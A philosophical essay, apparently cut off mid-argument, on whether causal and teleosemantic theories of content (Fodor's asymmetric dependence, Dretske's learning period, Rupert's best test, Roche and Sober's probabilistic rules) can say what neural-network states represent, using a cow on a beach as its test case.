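# Causal Contact, Misleading Context and the Content of AI Models' Concepts

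## What would make a state inside a model a concept of cows?

A theory of content tries to explain why a thought is about one kind of thing rather than another. When someone thinks about cows, they have an internal state, presumably some pattern of brain activity, that stands for cows. Since the 1970s, a number of philosophers have held that this state is about cows because cows cause it. Artificial neural networks also have internal states. Some become active in response to pictures of cows or sentences about them, and researchers routinely describe these states as representing cows. Whether that description is right depends a good deal on how one explains errors.

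The philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied the standard example. In the version in the lecture notes *PHL471*, a man called Jones sees a cow on a dark night and says "There is a horse." Most people would say that Jones has the concept of a horse and has misapplied it, not that he lacks the concept or that his word "horse" covers cows in poor light. Now suppose that an image-recognition network has correctly labelled thousands of cows in pastures, but labels a clear daylight photograph of a cow on a beach "dog" and ranks "cow" far down its list. One could say that the network, like Jones, has the concept of a cow and has misapplied it. But one could also suspect that the state behind its label "cow" was never about cows, and has always responded to something like a large animal on grass.

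The cases differ in some ways. Jones's horse state comes on when there is no horse, which is a false alarm, whereas the network's cow state stays off when there is a cow, which is a miss. A closer match for Jones would be a network that returned "cow" for an empty meadow. Darkness also only removes evidence, but a beach adds evidence that usually goes with things other than cows. And Jones can walk up to the fence, see that the animal is a cow and correct himself.

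### Meaning, application and evidence

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists and philosophers have used the word "concept" both for a mental representation that refers to things in the world and for the body of information a thinker uses to sort those things and reason about them. The encyclopedia calls the representation a "concept" and the information a "conception", a distinction that matters a great deal for networks.

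A concept of cows is an internal state that a system uses to classify and think about cows. Its content is what it is about, which determines when a use of it is correct. Its extension is the set of things it is true of, which here is every cow, including cows on beaches and cows the thinker will never meet. A tokening is one occasion on which the state is active. Jones has used one type of state for horses all his life, and on the dark night an animal outside its extension caused another tokening of it.

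The encyclopedia's standard is stricter than this. It treats concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thought, and many theorists add that a thinker must be able to recombine them freely, so that anyone who can think that birds fly can also use the concept of birds in other thoughts. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between "r" and "l", but that doesn't give them a concept of either sound. An image classifier would probably fail the stricter test. But the puzzle about the beach arises even without conscious thought, because any state that a system uses to sort things, and that can be wrong, needs a content that determines when it is wrong.

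There are now three separate questions about Jones: what his state is about, whether he applied it correctly that night, and what he relied on in applying it. The answer to the second depends on the answer to the first and on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief about sunshine. If it had been a belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false. So we have to decide what a state means before we can judge whether Jones, or a network, has applied it correctly.

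The third question has a messier answer, because people go by typical features, remembered examples and small theories of what makes a thing what it is, and they switch among these from one occasion to the next. People are slower to classify a penguin as a bird, since it lacks some features of typical birds, but they still do. When the psychologist Frank Keil tested children, they said that an animal born a skunk was still a skunk after it had come to look and act like a cat. On the theories of reference that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as dominant, a person can even be badly wrong about a whole kind and still have a concept that refers to it, as when someone believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. So the features, examples or theories a person uses do not determine, in any simple way, what that person is thinking about.

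An experiment showing that a classifier relies on grass tells us what evidence the classifier uses, but not yet what its internal state represents. Similarly, Jones's reliance on silhouettes doesn't show that he thinks about silhouettes. Still, the two questions can't be wholly independent. If only grass ever activated the state, whether or not an animal was standing on it, calling the state a concept of cows would seem unjustified.

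### Two accounts of where content comes from

Causal theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent versions to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. The picture resembles both twins equally, so what makes it a picture of Judy is her part in producing it. Fodor (1984) argues similarly in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that however closely two tigers resemble each other, only one of them left a given set of prints. To explain concepts, the theory must move from single causes and effects to a reliable link between cows as a kind and occurrences of a type of state. Informational theories state that link as a probability or a lawful correlation. All of these theories add that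 the causing must happen in the right way, because a fox in bad light or a blow to the head can also set off the dog state, and a theory that counted every cause would make the state mean "dog or fox or blow to the head".

The main rival is conceptual role theory, which holds that a representation gets its content at least partly from its links to other representations. For example, "bachelor" gets its meaning in part from the inference to "unmarried", and "kill" from the inference to "die". Fodor held a view of this kind in the 1960s and then spent decades attacking it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his objection that nobody knows how to separate the links that make up a meaning from those that only record what a thinker believes. If all the links count, any two people with different odd beliefs share no concepts at all. Yet people can hold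 wild views about things and still understand what they are talking about. Berkeley believed that chairs are mental, but it would be strange to say he had no concept of a chair. In Fodor's own account, knowing that dogs bark helps connect the concept DOG to dogs, but it is a fact about the "engineering", not part of what DOG means.

This dispute bears directly on the beach photograph. Say that a network's cow state has strong connections to grass. A conceptual role theorist may count grass as part of its content. A follower of Fodor will ask only whether the state is locked onto cows, and will treat grass as one of the means by which that happens, if it does happen. (Conceptual role is also the obvious theory to reach for with a model trained only on text, which can acquire links among words without meeting an animal.)

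### Meaning that can be false

Smoke means fire, and measles spots mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it can't be false: if nothing was burning, the smoke didn't mean fire. A sentence, however, can be false and still keep its meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing even if Colleen is well, while her spots could not mean measles unless she had the disease. Beliefs are like sentences in this way, and so is whatever happened in Jones's head, if he made a mistake.

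Causation by itself seems to give a state only content that cannot be false, which is a difficulty for causal theories. Fodor argues that a merely possible thing cannot cause anything, so if a cow caused the state, there was a cow. If the state's content is just its cause, then the state was true whenever it occurred, and so was never false. Appealing to correlations instead of single causes does not obviously help, because correlations can be strong or weak but not mistaken.

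*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, illustrates the same gap with an example. Two people look at the same scene, one of them through prisms that flip the image reaching her eyes. She reaches left for objects on her right, but her visual states depend on the scene as tightly as the other person's and carry just as much information about where things are. Anyone who defines representation as carrying information therefore has no ground for saying that her visual system got the locations wrong. Similarly, finding that a state in a network correlates with cows shows only that it carries information about cows, as smoke does about fire. Even a tighter correlation wouldn't show that the state can misrepresent anything.

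### What there is inside a network

A neural network is a large arithmetic function built from simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The activations of the *n* units in a layer form a list, or vector, **h** = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), which one can picture as a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is another list of *n* numbers, **v**, and the sum

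**v · h** = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ

measures how far the point lies along it (taking **v** to have length one).

Directions matter because a pattern across hundreds of units may correlate with cows even when no single unit does. To look for such a pattern, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off **h**, commonly by checking whether **v · h** passes some threshold. A tokening of a network's cow state could be one unit firing or **h** reaching far enough along a direction. A successful probe establishes only that the information is present in a convenient format. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from the further claim that the network *uses* the information, meaning that the state affects later processing. If a direction tracks cows well but has no effect on later processing, the network does not use it to classify anything.

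An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and uses its weights to compute a score for each label on a fixed list. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with labels that people have given the pictures, and adjusts every weight a little so that the right label would have scored higher. Early layers often come to respond to edges, and later layers to parts of objects and larger structures (Landau and Keren, *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026).

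A language model receives text divided into words and fragments of words, which engineers call tokens (unrelated to tokenings), and computes a probability for each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This training uses only what people have written, and involves no cows or pictures of cows. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Its image component has often learned from captioned pictures, through a procedure that moves the vectors for a picture and its caption closer together and the vectors for mismatched pairs further apart.

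An output unit labelled "cow" gets that meaning from the people who use the label. A flag refers to France because people adopted a convention, and Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, makes the comparison with a computer circuit that refers to a horse because a human being interprets it that way. The philosophical question is what a circuit is about when nobody interprets it. Landau and Keren think that machine-learning researchers mostly manage without asking this. They accept the engineering sense of "representation", which covers any internal encoding that helps a model with a task. They object to moving from that sense to claims about what a model represents in the world, because an internal state may vary with distant objects, with the light or pixels that carry their effects, with background conditions and with the causes of error, and correlation does not determine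 which of these is its content.

### The question that misleading context raises

Context is misleading when a thing's surroundings, or the words used around it, usually go with a different category. A cow on a beach is one example. Text can also mislead in this way. A passage might describe an animal that chews the cud and gives milk, but place it in a stable with a saddle on its back and a jockey waiting, so that most of the nearby words are ones usually associated with horses.

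When a model gives the wrong answer in such a setting, its output is wrong by the standard of the people who read it, for whom "cow" means cow. But the wrong label on the photograph doesn't settle the content of the state behind it. If the content is *cow*, the beach led the model into an error, much as the dark led Jones into one. If it is something closer to *cow in a pasture*, the state was correctly inactive, since there was no pasture, and the mistake was made by whoever took it for a concept of cows. It is also possible that nothing about the state makes one of these its content rather than the other.

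When a model misclassifies something in a misleading context, it may be misapplying a concept that contact with instances had already fixed, or its state may never have meant that category. A causal theorist who favors the first explanation for networks has to be able to defend it for Jones too, even though a cow caused his horse state.

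## How do causal theories tell a mistake from a different concept?

A causal theorist has to explain, using only facts about causes, why Jones was mistaken on the dark night. But the same facts are consistent with his state meaning *horse or cow on a dark night*, in which case he was right. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out this alternative the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content joins two kinds of thing with an "or".

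Fodor argued in 1984 that an appeal to correlation makes the problem worse. Suppose that a state's content is whatever the state correlates with best, and that horses cause most tokenings of Jones's state while cows in the dark cause the few others. The state then correlates better with the disjunction "horse or cow in the dark" than with horses, so its content should be the disjunction. Any further source of error, such as a donkey seen from a distance, is added to the disjunction in the same way. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, allow that a few beliefs might have contents that are never false, but they think a theory goes too far if it makes false belief impossible.

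Some causes of a thought don't involve a mistake, but a causal theory must still exclude them from the concept's content. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, and milk makes them think of cows, but someone who thinks of a cow on seeing milk hasn't mistaken the milk for a cow.

Causal theories also face the distality problem, which is to explain why a concept refers to one link in a causal chain and not another. A cow reflects light, a camera turns the light into pixel values, the early layers of a network respond to the pixels, and eventually a unit fires. The arrangement of pixels and the farmer who let the cow out are also causes of the firing, so a theory must explain why the firing means the cow instead. Roche and Sober separate this problem from the disjunction problem by timing. *Cow or horse* is a rival to *cow* that describes the same moment,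 whereas the pixels come later than the cow and the farmer's act comes earlier.

The rival content raised by the beach photograph, *cow in a pasture*, is narrower than *cow*, while Fodor's disjunctions are wider. If a concept's content is wider than we assumed, some apparent false alarms are correct, and if it is narrower, some apparent misses are. A theory has to rule out both possibilities to help with networks, although philosophers have mostly worried about false alarms.

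### Normal conditions

Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. In his example, twelve rings on a tree stump mean twelve years because a tree adds one ring a year in an ordinary climate. A drought can make the number wrong without changing what the rings mean. For vision, normal conditions would include good light, a moderate distance and nothing in the way. Cows don't set off Jones's horse state in those conditions, so on this account they aren't part of its content, and the state is false when a cow sets it off on a dark night.

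Fodor pointed out that a claim about what something represents in normal conditions doesn't settle what it represents in abnormal ones. Suppose wood-boring insects have left marks exactly like tree rings. If the climate had been normal and the insects absent, the rings would have represented the tree's age. It doesn't follow that the insects' marks misrepresent the tree's age, since they could equally represent the insects' work. Similarly, even if Jones's state means *horse* by day, it may not mean *horse* at night, when cows can also cause it. We need a reason to think its content stays the same at night, and anyone who had such a reason would already have solved the disjunction problem.

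It is also unclear what makes a condition normal. For instruments, we decide this by their purpose. A voltmeter with corroded terminals that reads zero is giving a false reading, because people built it to measure voltage. Fodor contrasted this with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with both his body temperature and the air temperature. Nobody made the coin to measure either one, and there seems to be no fact about which temperature it represents and which is a background condition. He concluded that the distinction needs purposes, and that for minds these would have to be natural functions, which is the approach teleosemantics takes. He also accepted the consequence that beliefs formed in the right conditions by properly working mechanisms could not be false.

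A network can overlook a cow on a beach even when the light is good and the animal is in plain view, which are normal viewing conditions by ordinary standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that someone who confuses foxes with dogs under normal conditions may have no representation of dogs, only one of the wider family that includes both. By similar reasoning, a network that overlooks cows in clear daylight has no state that means *cow*. A defender of the normal-conditions account could add the usual surroundings to the list of normal conditions, so that beaches count as abnormal for cows. But the defender would then have to explain why grass is a condition under which the state means *cow* rather than part of what the state means. Even on grass and in perfect light, the cow still acts on the network through pixels, so appealing to normal conditions doesn't solve the distality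 problem of why the state represents the cow rather than the pixels.

### Dretske's learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that a cow is present only if its occurrence raises the probability that a cow is present from below 1 to 1. Such a state also guarantees that an animal is present, since every cow is an animal. Dretske therefore added, roughly, that a state's content is the most specific thing it guarantees.

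If even one fox sets off the dog state, the probability of a dog, given the state, falls below 1. So if content required a probability of 1 at all times, no state could have a content and be wrong. Dretske therefore applied the requirement only to a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that the examples are good and the signals strong, so that only dogs set off the dog state. Once the state has its content, a weaker signal can set it off without a dog, producing a false belief.

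Fodor made two brief objections. There is no definite moment when a child stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest, and a theory about learned states gives innate ones no way to be false. But his main objection would hold even if learning had a definite end. Suppose that Jones never met a cow in the dark while he was learning about horses. If he had, it would have set off his horse state, as one did later. Information, in Dretske's sense, depends on lawful connections, which cover what would have happened as well as what did. So the connection Jones acquired during training already ran from horses, or cows in the dark, to the state, and his later tokening was true.

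Dretske can't easily reply that unrealized cases don't count, because he relies on them elsewhere. He considered a planet with two substances that both look like water, and a learner who has encountered only one of them. On his view, the learner's concept covers both, since the other substance would have had the same effect.

He could say that a teacher would have corrected Jones for calling a dark cow a horse, but not for calling a horse a horse. Fodor thinks neither of them should accept this reply, because content would then depend on what the teacher meant the pupil to learn, and meaning something is what a causal theory is supposed to explain. This objection seems decisive if the correction has to come from someone with intentions. It is less clearly decisive for a network, whose training has a definite last step and a mechanical rule for correcting errors, though people still choose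 the labels.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor later dropped normal conditions and learning periods and instead compared a state's causes with each other. He kept the basic formula of informational theories, which *Naturalizing Content* gives as a lawful link between a property and its symbol. In 1987, and in a revised version in 1990, he added that the wrong causes produce the symbol only because the right cause does. Lancaster University's notes illustrate this one-way dependence with paging. One can page a person only if she already has a name, but one can name her without ever paging her.

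Let "cow", in quotation marks, stand for an internal state. Putting together the statements in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and in Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, "cow" means *cow* if:

1. It is a law that cows cause "cow"s.
2. Cows have actually caused some "cow"s.
3. If things of any other kind cause "cow"s, and do so because they are of that kind, then their causing "cow"s depends on cows causing "cow"s, and not the other way round.
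4. The dependence in condition 3 holds at a single time and isn't just a matter of history.

Condition 2 ties the state to things that exist, which makes it hard to see how a simple symbol could mean *unicorn*. Condition 4 is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dog. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but the saliva doesn't mean *food*. The conditions are supposed to be sufficient but not necessary, so a state that fails them might still get its content another way.

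Jones passes Fodor's test if we describe him the way Fodor would. If the link between horses and his state were broken, dark cows would no longer set off the state, since they did so only because he took them for horses. If his night vision improved so that cows no longer fooled him, horses would still set it off. A law that connects horses or dark cows with the state depends in the same way on the law about horses alone. This seems to solve the disjunction problem without requiring us to decide when Jones stopped learning. The proposal also makes a claim about what would happen if one link were broken, and an experimenter can test that claim in a network by intervening on it.

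It is harder for Fodor's theory to explain why a state means dogs rather than the patterns through which dogs affect it. If dogs affected the state only through one visual pattern, which is unrealistic, breaking the link between the pattern and the state would also stop dogs from affecting it. But changing the way dogs look would break the link between dogs and the state while leaving the old pattern able to trigger it. The effect of dogs would therefore depend on the effect of the pattern and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state would mean the pattern. In reality, dogs affect the state through many patterns and sounds. Breaking any one of these links leaves dogs able to affect the state through the others, and changing dogs leaves all the patterns able to trigger it. No single link is basic, so the conditions assign no content at all. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that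 his theory avoids this outcome, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute them in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. Networks seem to be a bad case for Fodor, because an image classifier would respond to the old pixel arrays just as before even if every dog turned bright blue tomorrow.

Other objections concern causes that don't depend on the right one. A surgeon with well-placed electrodes could presumably set off the brain activity that constitutes someone's "cow" without relying on cows. Condition 3 covers every other cause, so one independent cause is enough to violate it. Uslu, who thinks the theory may survive this and several other objections, also reports one about milk. A horse can pass for a cow because the two animals share features, but milk doesn't look like a cow, and it is not obvious why milk would stop causing "cow" if cows did.

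*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* generalizes the point by looking at mechanisms. The process by which cows set off "cow" includes parts that the other causes don't use. If only those parts were removed, cows would no longer set off "cow" but the other causes still would, so the dependence that Fodor needs isn't there. Milk, for example, sets off "cow" through memory and association, and could presumably still do so if the pathway for recognizing cows on sight were damaged. This may be the most serious of the objections, because it doesn't rely on anything exotic like electrodes. If it is right, ordinary thinkers with ordinary concepts don't meet the conditions.

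There is no asymmetry between kinds that a thinker can't tell apart. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could distinguish. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering their mental state would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa, so each depended on the other. A classifier that receives the same pixels from a cow and a good plastic cow is in a similar position.

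Critics have also asked why the dependence should hold. A "cow" in the brain is a chemical and electrical event, and many things might produce it. The natural answer is that horses produce it only when we take them for cows, but "take them for cows" already presupposes that the state means *cow*. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, observes that the condition can be restated as the claim that false tokenings depend on true ones, and leaves open whether Fodor has assumed the distinction he set out to explain. One could avoid the circularity by saying that horses cause the state because they look like cows in the dark. But then both animals cause it through a shared look, which becomes the best candidate for its content. Voltolini (1998), in *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning*, adds that some asymmetric dependencies have nothing to do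 with meaning, so even finding one would not be enough.

### Rupert's best test

Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) is much simpler. It covers only natural kinds, such as animal species and chemical substances, and simple mental terms for them. A term refers to the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of encounters with that kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a creature encounters three kinds of thing. A certain term is activated in four of six encounters with the first kind, all three with the second, and one of four with the third. The term refers to the second kind because that kind activates it in the highest proportion of encounters, even though the first kind has activated it more times in total. By this test, Jones's "horse" refers to horses, because horses set off the state nearly every time he meets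 them, while hardly any of the many cows he has met did. Electrodes don't affect the result as long as no one has used them on him, because only actual encounters count.

A great deal depends on the restriction to natural kinds, though. It rules out *horse or cow on a dark night*, which isn't a natural kind, and it has to rule out the retinal patterns that horses produce as well. Whenever the sight of a horse sets off the state, one of these patterns has set it off too, so horses can't be more efficient than the patterns at setting it off. If a pattern can occur without a horse, horses may well be less efficient. It's hard to see why a theory of content should ignore the patterns, except that it gives the wrong answer if it doesn't. Questions are an awkward case too. A small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and if questions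 form a kind, the child's "pig" could end up referring to the question.

### Choosing a content by probability alone

Without the restriction to natural kinds, Rupert's test is just a comparison of conditional probabilities. Roche and Sober examine whether probabilities alone could determine a state's content, without teachers, functions or dependencies among laws. A purely probabilistic causal theory, in their sense, picks out the content using only the state's possible causes and the probabilities that connect those causes with the state's occurrence. These probabilities can't be anyone's degrees of belief, because a belief already has a content. They have to be objective in some sense, but Roche and Sober don't commit to a particular one.

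They consider eight theories, which come in four pairs. One member of each pair goes from the state to the world and uses Pr(X given B), the probability of the thing given the state. The other goes from the world to the state and uses Pr(B given X). For the content to be X, the relevant probability must be:

- equal to 1 (T1 and T2);
- higher than it would be without the condition, so that Pr(X given B) > Pr(X), or Pr(B given X) > Pr(B) (T3 and T4);
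- higher than the corresponding probability for any rival content (T5 and T6);
- raised by a larger amount than for any rival, as measured by Pr(X given B) − Pr(X), or by Pr(B given X) − Pr(B) (T7 and T8).

T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if a state makes cows more probable then cows make the state more probable. That leaves seven distinct theories. The requirement of certainty in T1 and T2 comes from Dretske, and T6 is close to Rupert's test.

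These rules can give different results. For example, suppose an internal unit either fires or doesn't fire on each of 1,000 images.

| Image | Number of images | Number on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 470 |
| Cow without grass | 25 | 10 |
| Grass without a cow | 25 | 15 |
| Neither | 475 | 5 |

The unit fires 500 times, and 480 of those images contain a cow, so Pr(cow given B) is 480/500, or 0.96. There are also 500 images with cows in the collection, so Pr(B given cow) happens to be 0.96 as well. Anyone who tested this unit on the whole collection would probably call it a good cow detector. Here are the figures for four candidate contents, all of them equally invented:

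| Candidate content | Pr(X) | Pr(X given B) | Pr(B given X) | Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.500 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.460 |
| Grass | 0.500 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.470 |
| Cow or grass | 0.525 | 0.99 | 0.943 | 0.465 |
| Cow on grass | 0.475 | 0.94 | 0.989 | 0.465 |

None of the rules T1–T8 makes *cow* the unit's only content. Under T5, the content is the candidate with the highest probability given the signal, so the unit means *cow or grass*. Under T6, it is the candidate that gives the signal the highest probability, so the unit means *cow on grass*, and T8 gives the same result. Under T7, it is the candidate whose probability the signal raises most, so the unit means *grass*. None of the four candidates qualifies under T1 or T2, because none of the probabilities is 1, and all four qualify under T3/T4.

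*Cow* scores below *grass* because the unit fires on 485 images with grass and 480 with cows, and the two are equally common in the collection. Any rule that uses only these figures and rewards a closer fit will put *grass* first. The difference comes entirely from the 50 images that show one without the other. If the unit had fired on 15 of the grassless cows and 10 of the empty meadows, T7 would have selected *cow*. Rupert's restriction removes *cow or grass* and *cow on grass*, but if grass counts as a natural kind, *grass* still beats *cow*, by 0.97 to 0.96.

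The verdicts also depend on the collection of images. Suppose that 25 of the cows stand on grass and 475 don't, and that the unit fires at the same rate as before on each type of image. It will now fire about 235 times, and *cow or grass* will have the largest rise, about 0.45, compared with 0.41 for *cow* and 0.12 for *grass*. T7 has switched from *grass* to *cow or grass*, though nothing inside the network has changed. A causal theorist may accept that content depends on surroundings, but would still have to say which surroundings count.

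### Why none of the rules solves both problems

The invented example isn't quite the disjunction problem as Roche and Sober define it, because cows and grass often occur together. They consider two causes, X and Y, that never occur together but can each occur with B, and compare X, Y and X-or-Y as contents. A theory can handle the problem if, for some possible set of probabilities, it implies that the content is X rather than Y or X-or-Y. This requirement is very weak, since the probabilities needn't resemble those of any real thinker. Roche and Sober count meeting it as only a minor victory, though they consider failure fatal to a theory.

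T5 fails because X and Y exclude each other, which makes Pr(X-or-Y given B) the sum of Pr(X given B) and Pr(Y given B), and so always higher than either. T1 fails because Y sometimes accompanies the state, which keeps Pr(X given B) below 1. The other theories all pass, but in the case Roche and Sober use to show this, Y makes the state less likely, whereas foxes at a distance presumably make a dog state more likely.

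For the distality problem, they take a chain in which a remote cause leads to X, X leads to a proximate cause P, and P leads to B. Each event raises the probability of later ones and "screens off" earlier ones from them. Once we know whether P has occurred, for example, learning about X makes no difference to the probability of B. If X is a cow and P a pattern of pixels, the cow can affect the network's response only through the pattern.

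This is enough to defeat T6. The probability of B given X is

Pr(B given X) = Pr(P given X) × Pr(B given P) + Pr(not-P given X) × Pr(B given not-P).

The right-hand side is an average of Pr(B given P) and Pr(B given not-P), weighted by how often cows produce the pattern. The pattern makes B more likely, so Pr(B given P) is the larger of the two, and the average is lower than Pr(B given P) unless cows always produce the pattern, which the definition rules out. So the state is always more probable given the pattern than given the cow. T2 and T8 fail for the same reason. T7 fails because the state always raises the probability of the pattern by more than it raises the probability of the cow. T3/T4 doesn't single out one link in the chain, since every link passes its test, and T1 can't select X without also selecting P.

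Only T5 passes. A state can make a distant thing more probable than any particular pattern, because the thing may be present when the pattern isn't. In Roche and Sober's numerical case, the probabilities given B are about 0.68 for X, 0.64 for the remote cause and 0.63 for the proximate one. A cow also produces a different arrangement of pixels each time, so given the state, each specific arrangement is much less probable than a cow. But the disjunction of all those arrangements might well be more probable than the cow.

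| Rule for the content of B | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Pr(X given B) = 1 | fails | fails |
| T2: Pr(B given X) = 1 | passes | fails |
| T3/T4: Pr(X given B) > Pr(X) | passes | fails |
| T5: highest Pr(X given B) | fails | passes |
| T6: highest Pr(B given X) | passes | fails |
| T7: largest Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) | passes | fails |
| T8: largest Pr(B given X) − Pr(B) | passes | fails |

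T5 passes exactly where most of the other theories fail, but Roche and Sober show that combining the theories still leaves at least one problem unsolved. This holds for all 240 combinations of two or more of the seven theories, 120 joined by "and" and 120 joined by "or". Joining two tests with "and" requires X to pass both, so T5 and T6 together fail wherever either one would exclude X. Joining them with "or" admits any rival that passes at least one of the tests, along with X.

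### Roche and Sober's way out

Roche and Sober try three repairs. One is to weaken each theory so that it gives only a sufficient condition or only a necessary condition for content. A rule that gives only a sufficient condition is useless here because it can never exclude a rival. Rules that give only a necessary condition pass and fail in the same cases as the original theories.

Another option is to use correlation as statisticians understand it. In Fodor's argument that a disjunction always correlates better than its parts, "correlation" means a single conditional probability. Pearson's coefficient also depends on how common each thing is, and by that measure the disjunction doesn't always correlate best. In the invented example, the coefficient is about 0.94 for *grass*, 0.93 for *cow or grass* and 0.92 for *cow*. So the argument Fodor used to introduce the problem is weaker than it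 looks. But a rule that selects the highest correlation still fails on distality, and so does a more complicated rule based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

They think the third repair, T11, has some promise. It squares both terms in T7's measure of a rise in probability, so the content is the X with the largest value of Pr(X given B)² − Pr(X)². This solves both problems as they define them. A difference of two squares equals the difference between the numbers times their sum, so T11 multiplies the old rise by a factor that is larger for common things. T11 can therefore select a cow over a pattern of pixels as the content, even though the state raises the probability of the pattern by more.

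Roche and Sober don't think T11 is the right theory. They call the measure strange-looking and see no reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them. T11 also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem in which X and Y both make the state more likely, as dogs and distant foxes presumably do. T7 would fail that version too, because when X and Y exclude each other, the rise for X-or-Y is the sum of their separate rises, which is larger than either one if both are positive. In the invented example, T11 selects *cow or grass*, which scores 0.70, over *cow*, which scores 0.67.

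Roche and Sober conclude from T11 that the failure of the other rules doesn't prove that no purely probabilistic theory can work. They compare the project with adaptationism in biology, the attempt to explain organisms' traits by natural selection, which nobody should abandon just because it hasn't yet explained some particular trait. That is fair, but T11 offers little support for the project because it fails once the test becomes a little more realistic. Roche and Sober also say that if purely probabilistic theories did fail, this would be a further reason to look at theories that use something besides probabilities. For the invented unit, the added element would have to favor cows over grass even though the unit follows grass slightly more closely.

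## Does training settle what a network's internal states represent?

A causal theorist might look to the invented unit's history for a reason to say that it means *cow* and not *grass*. An image classifier's history can be unusually well documented, since engineers can record which images the network received, how people had labeled them and how every weight changed in response. Dretske's theory would treat this history as a learning period, while teleosemantics, the view that content depends on function, would treat it as a process of selection.

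### The learning period

Fodor's complaint that learning has no definite end doesn't apply to a network whose weights engineers freeze after the last training step. A large network can also fit the label of every training image. Its cow state then never activates on a training image without a cow, which meets Dretske's strict condition for those images.

But freezing the weights strengthens Fodor's main objection, that a cow seen in the dark would already have set off Jones's horse state while he was learning. Jones may have changed between his lessons and that night, but a frozen network computes the same function in use as it did after its last training step. If it labels an empty meadow "cow" today, it would have done so then too. And if every cow in the training images stood on grass, the cow state guaranteed grass as well as a cow. By Dretske's rule, its content would then be the more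 specific *cow on grass*, and it would be no error for the state to stay off when the network is shown a cow on a beach.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later came to hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function when learning recruits it because of what it indicates. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can be wrong. But Dretske kept his strict definition of indicating, so the state must still guarantee that its content is true while learning recruits it. Other versions of teleosemantics drop this requirement.

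### Training as selection

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Only pumping is their function, because it helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to representations. If a state's function is to come on when a cow is present, it is in error when it comes on without one.

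The selection needn't take generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals that count conditioning and other kinds of learning, and one that requires only that a process keep some items and lose others, without copying any. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, at least resembles this. The program computes the error *L* on some images, works out how *L* would change with a small change in each weight *w*, and then replaces

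*w* with *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η is a small positive number. Natural selection works on a population of rivals, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. But the weights end up where they are because moving them in that direction lowered the error, so their effects help to explain their values. If a unit lowered the error by responding to cows, gradient descent tended to preserve and strengthen that response. A teleosemanticist can then say that the unit has the function of detecting cows, and that it fails to perform it when it fires at an empty meadow.

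In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, John and Steve recommend this approach to researchers who study the insides of networks. They imagine a vector for horses that also activates for a cow at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present would overlook it or conclude that it had several meanings. John suggests asking what training optimized the vector to do, though he doesn't insist that this is the right account of purpose.

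Some readers of the dialogue doubted that selection works on the parts of a network. One commented that a network could recognize objects perfectly using units that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight, but the correction favors whatever contribution lowers the error given the other weights, and that contribution may not involve detecting anything we have a word for. Another commenter noted that later parts of a network may catch an earlier detector's mistakes. So a researcher can't infer from a network's accurate answers that any particular state inside it has the function of detecting cows.

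### The cow, the label or the grass

Suppose, though, that a single state does decide whether the network answers "cow". Let *p* be the probability the network gives this answer, and let *y* be 1 if annotators labelled the image "cow" and 0 if they didn't. With the most common measure of error, the log-loss, the derivative of the error with respect to the network's score for "cow" is *p* − *y*. Each correction therefore depends on the label and on what the network computed from the pixels, and a cow can affect the correction only through these.

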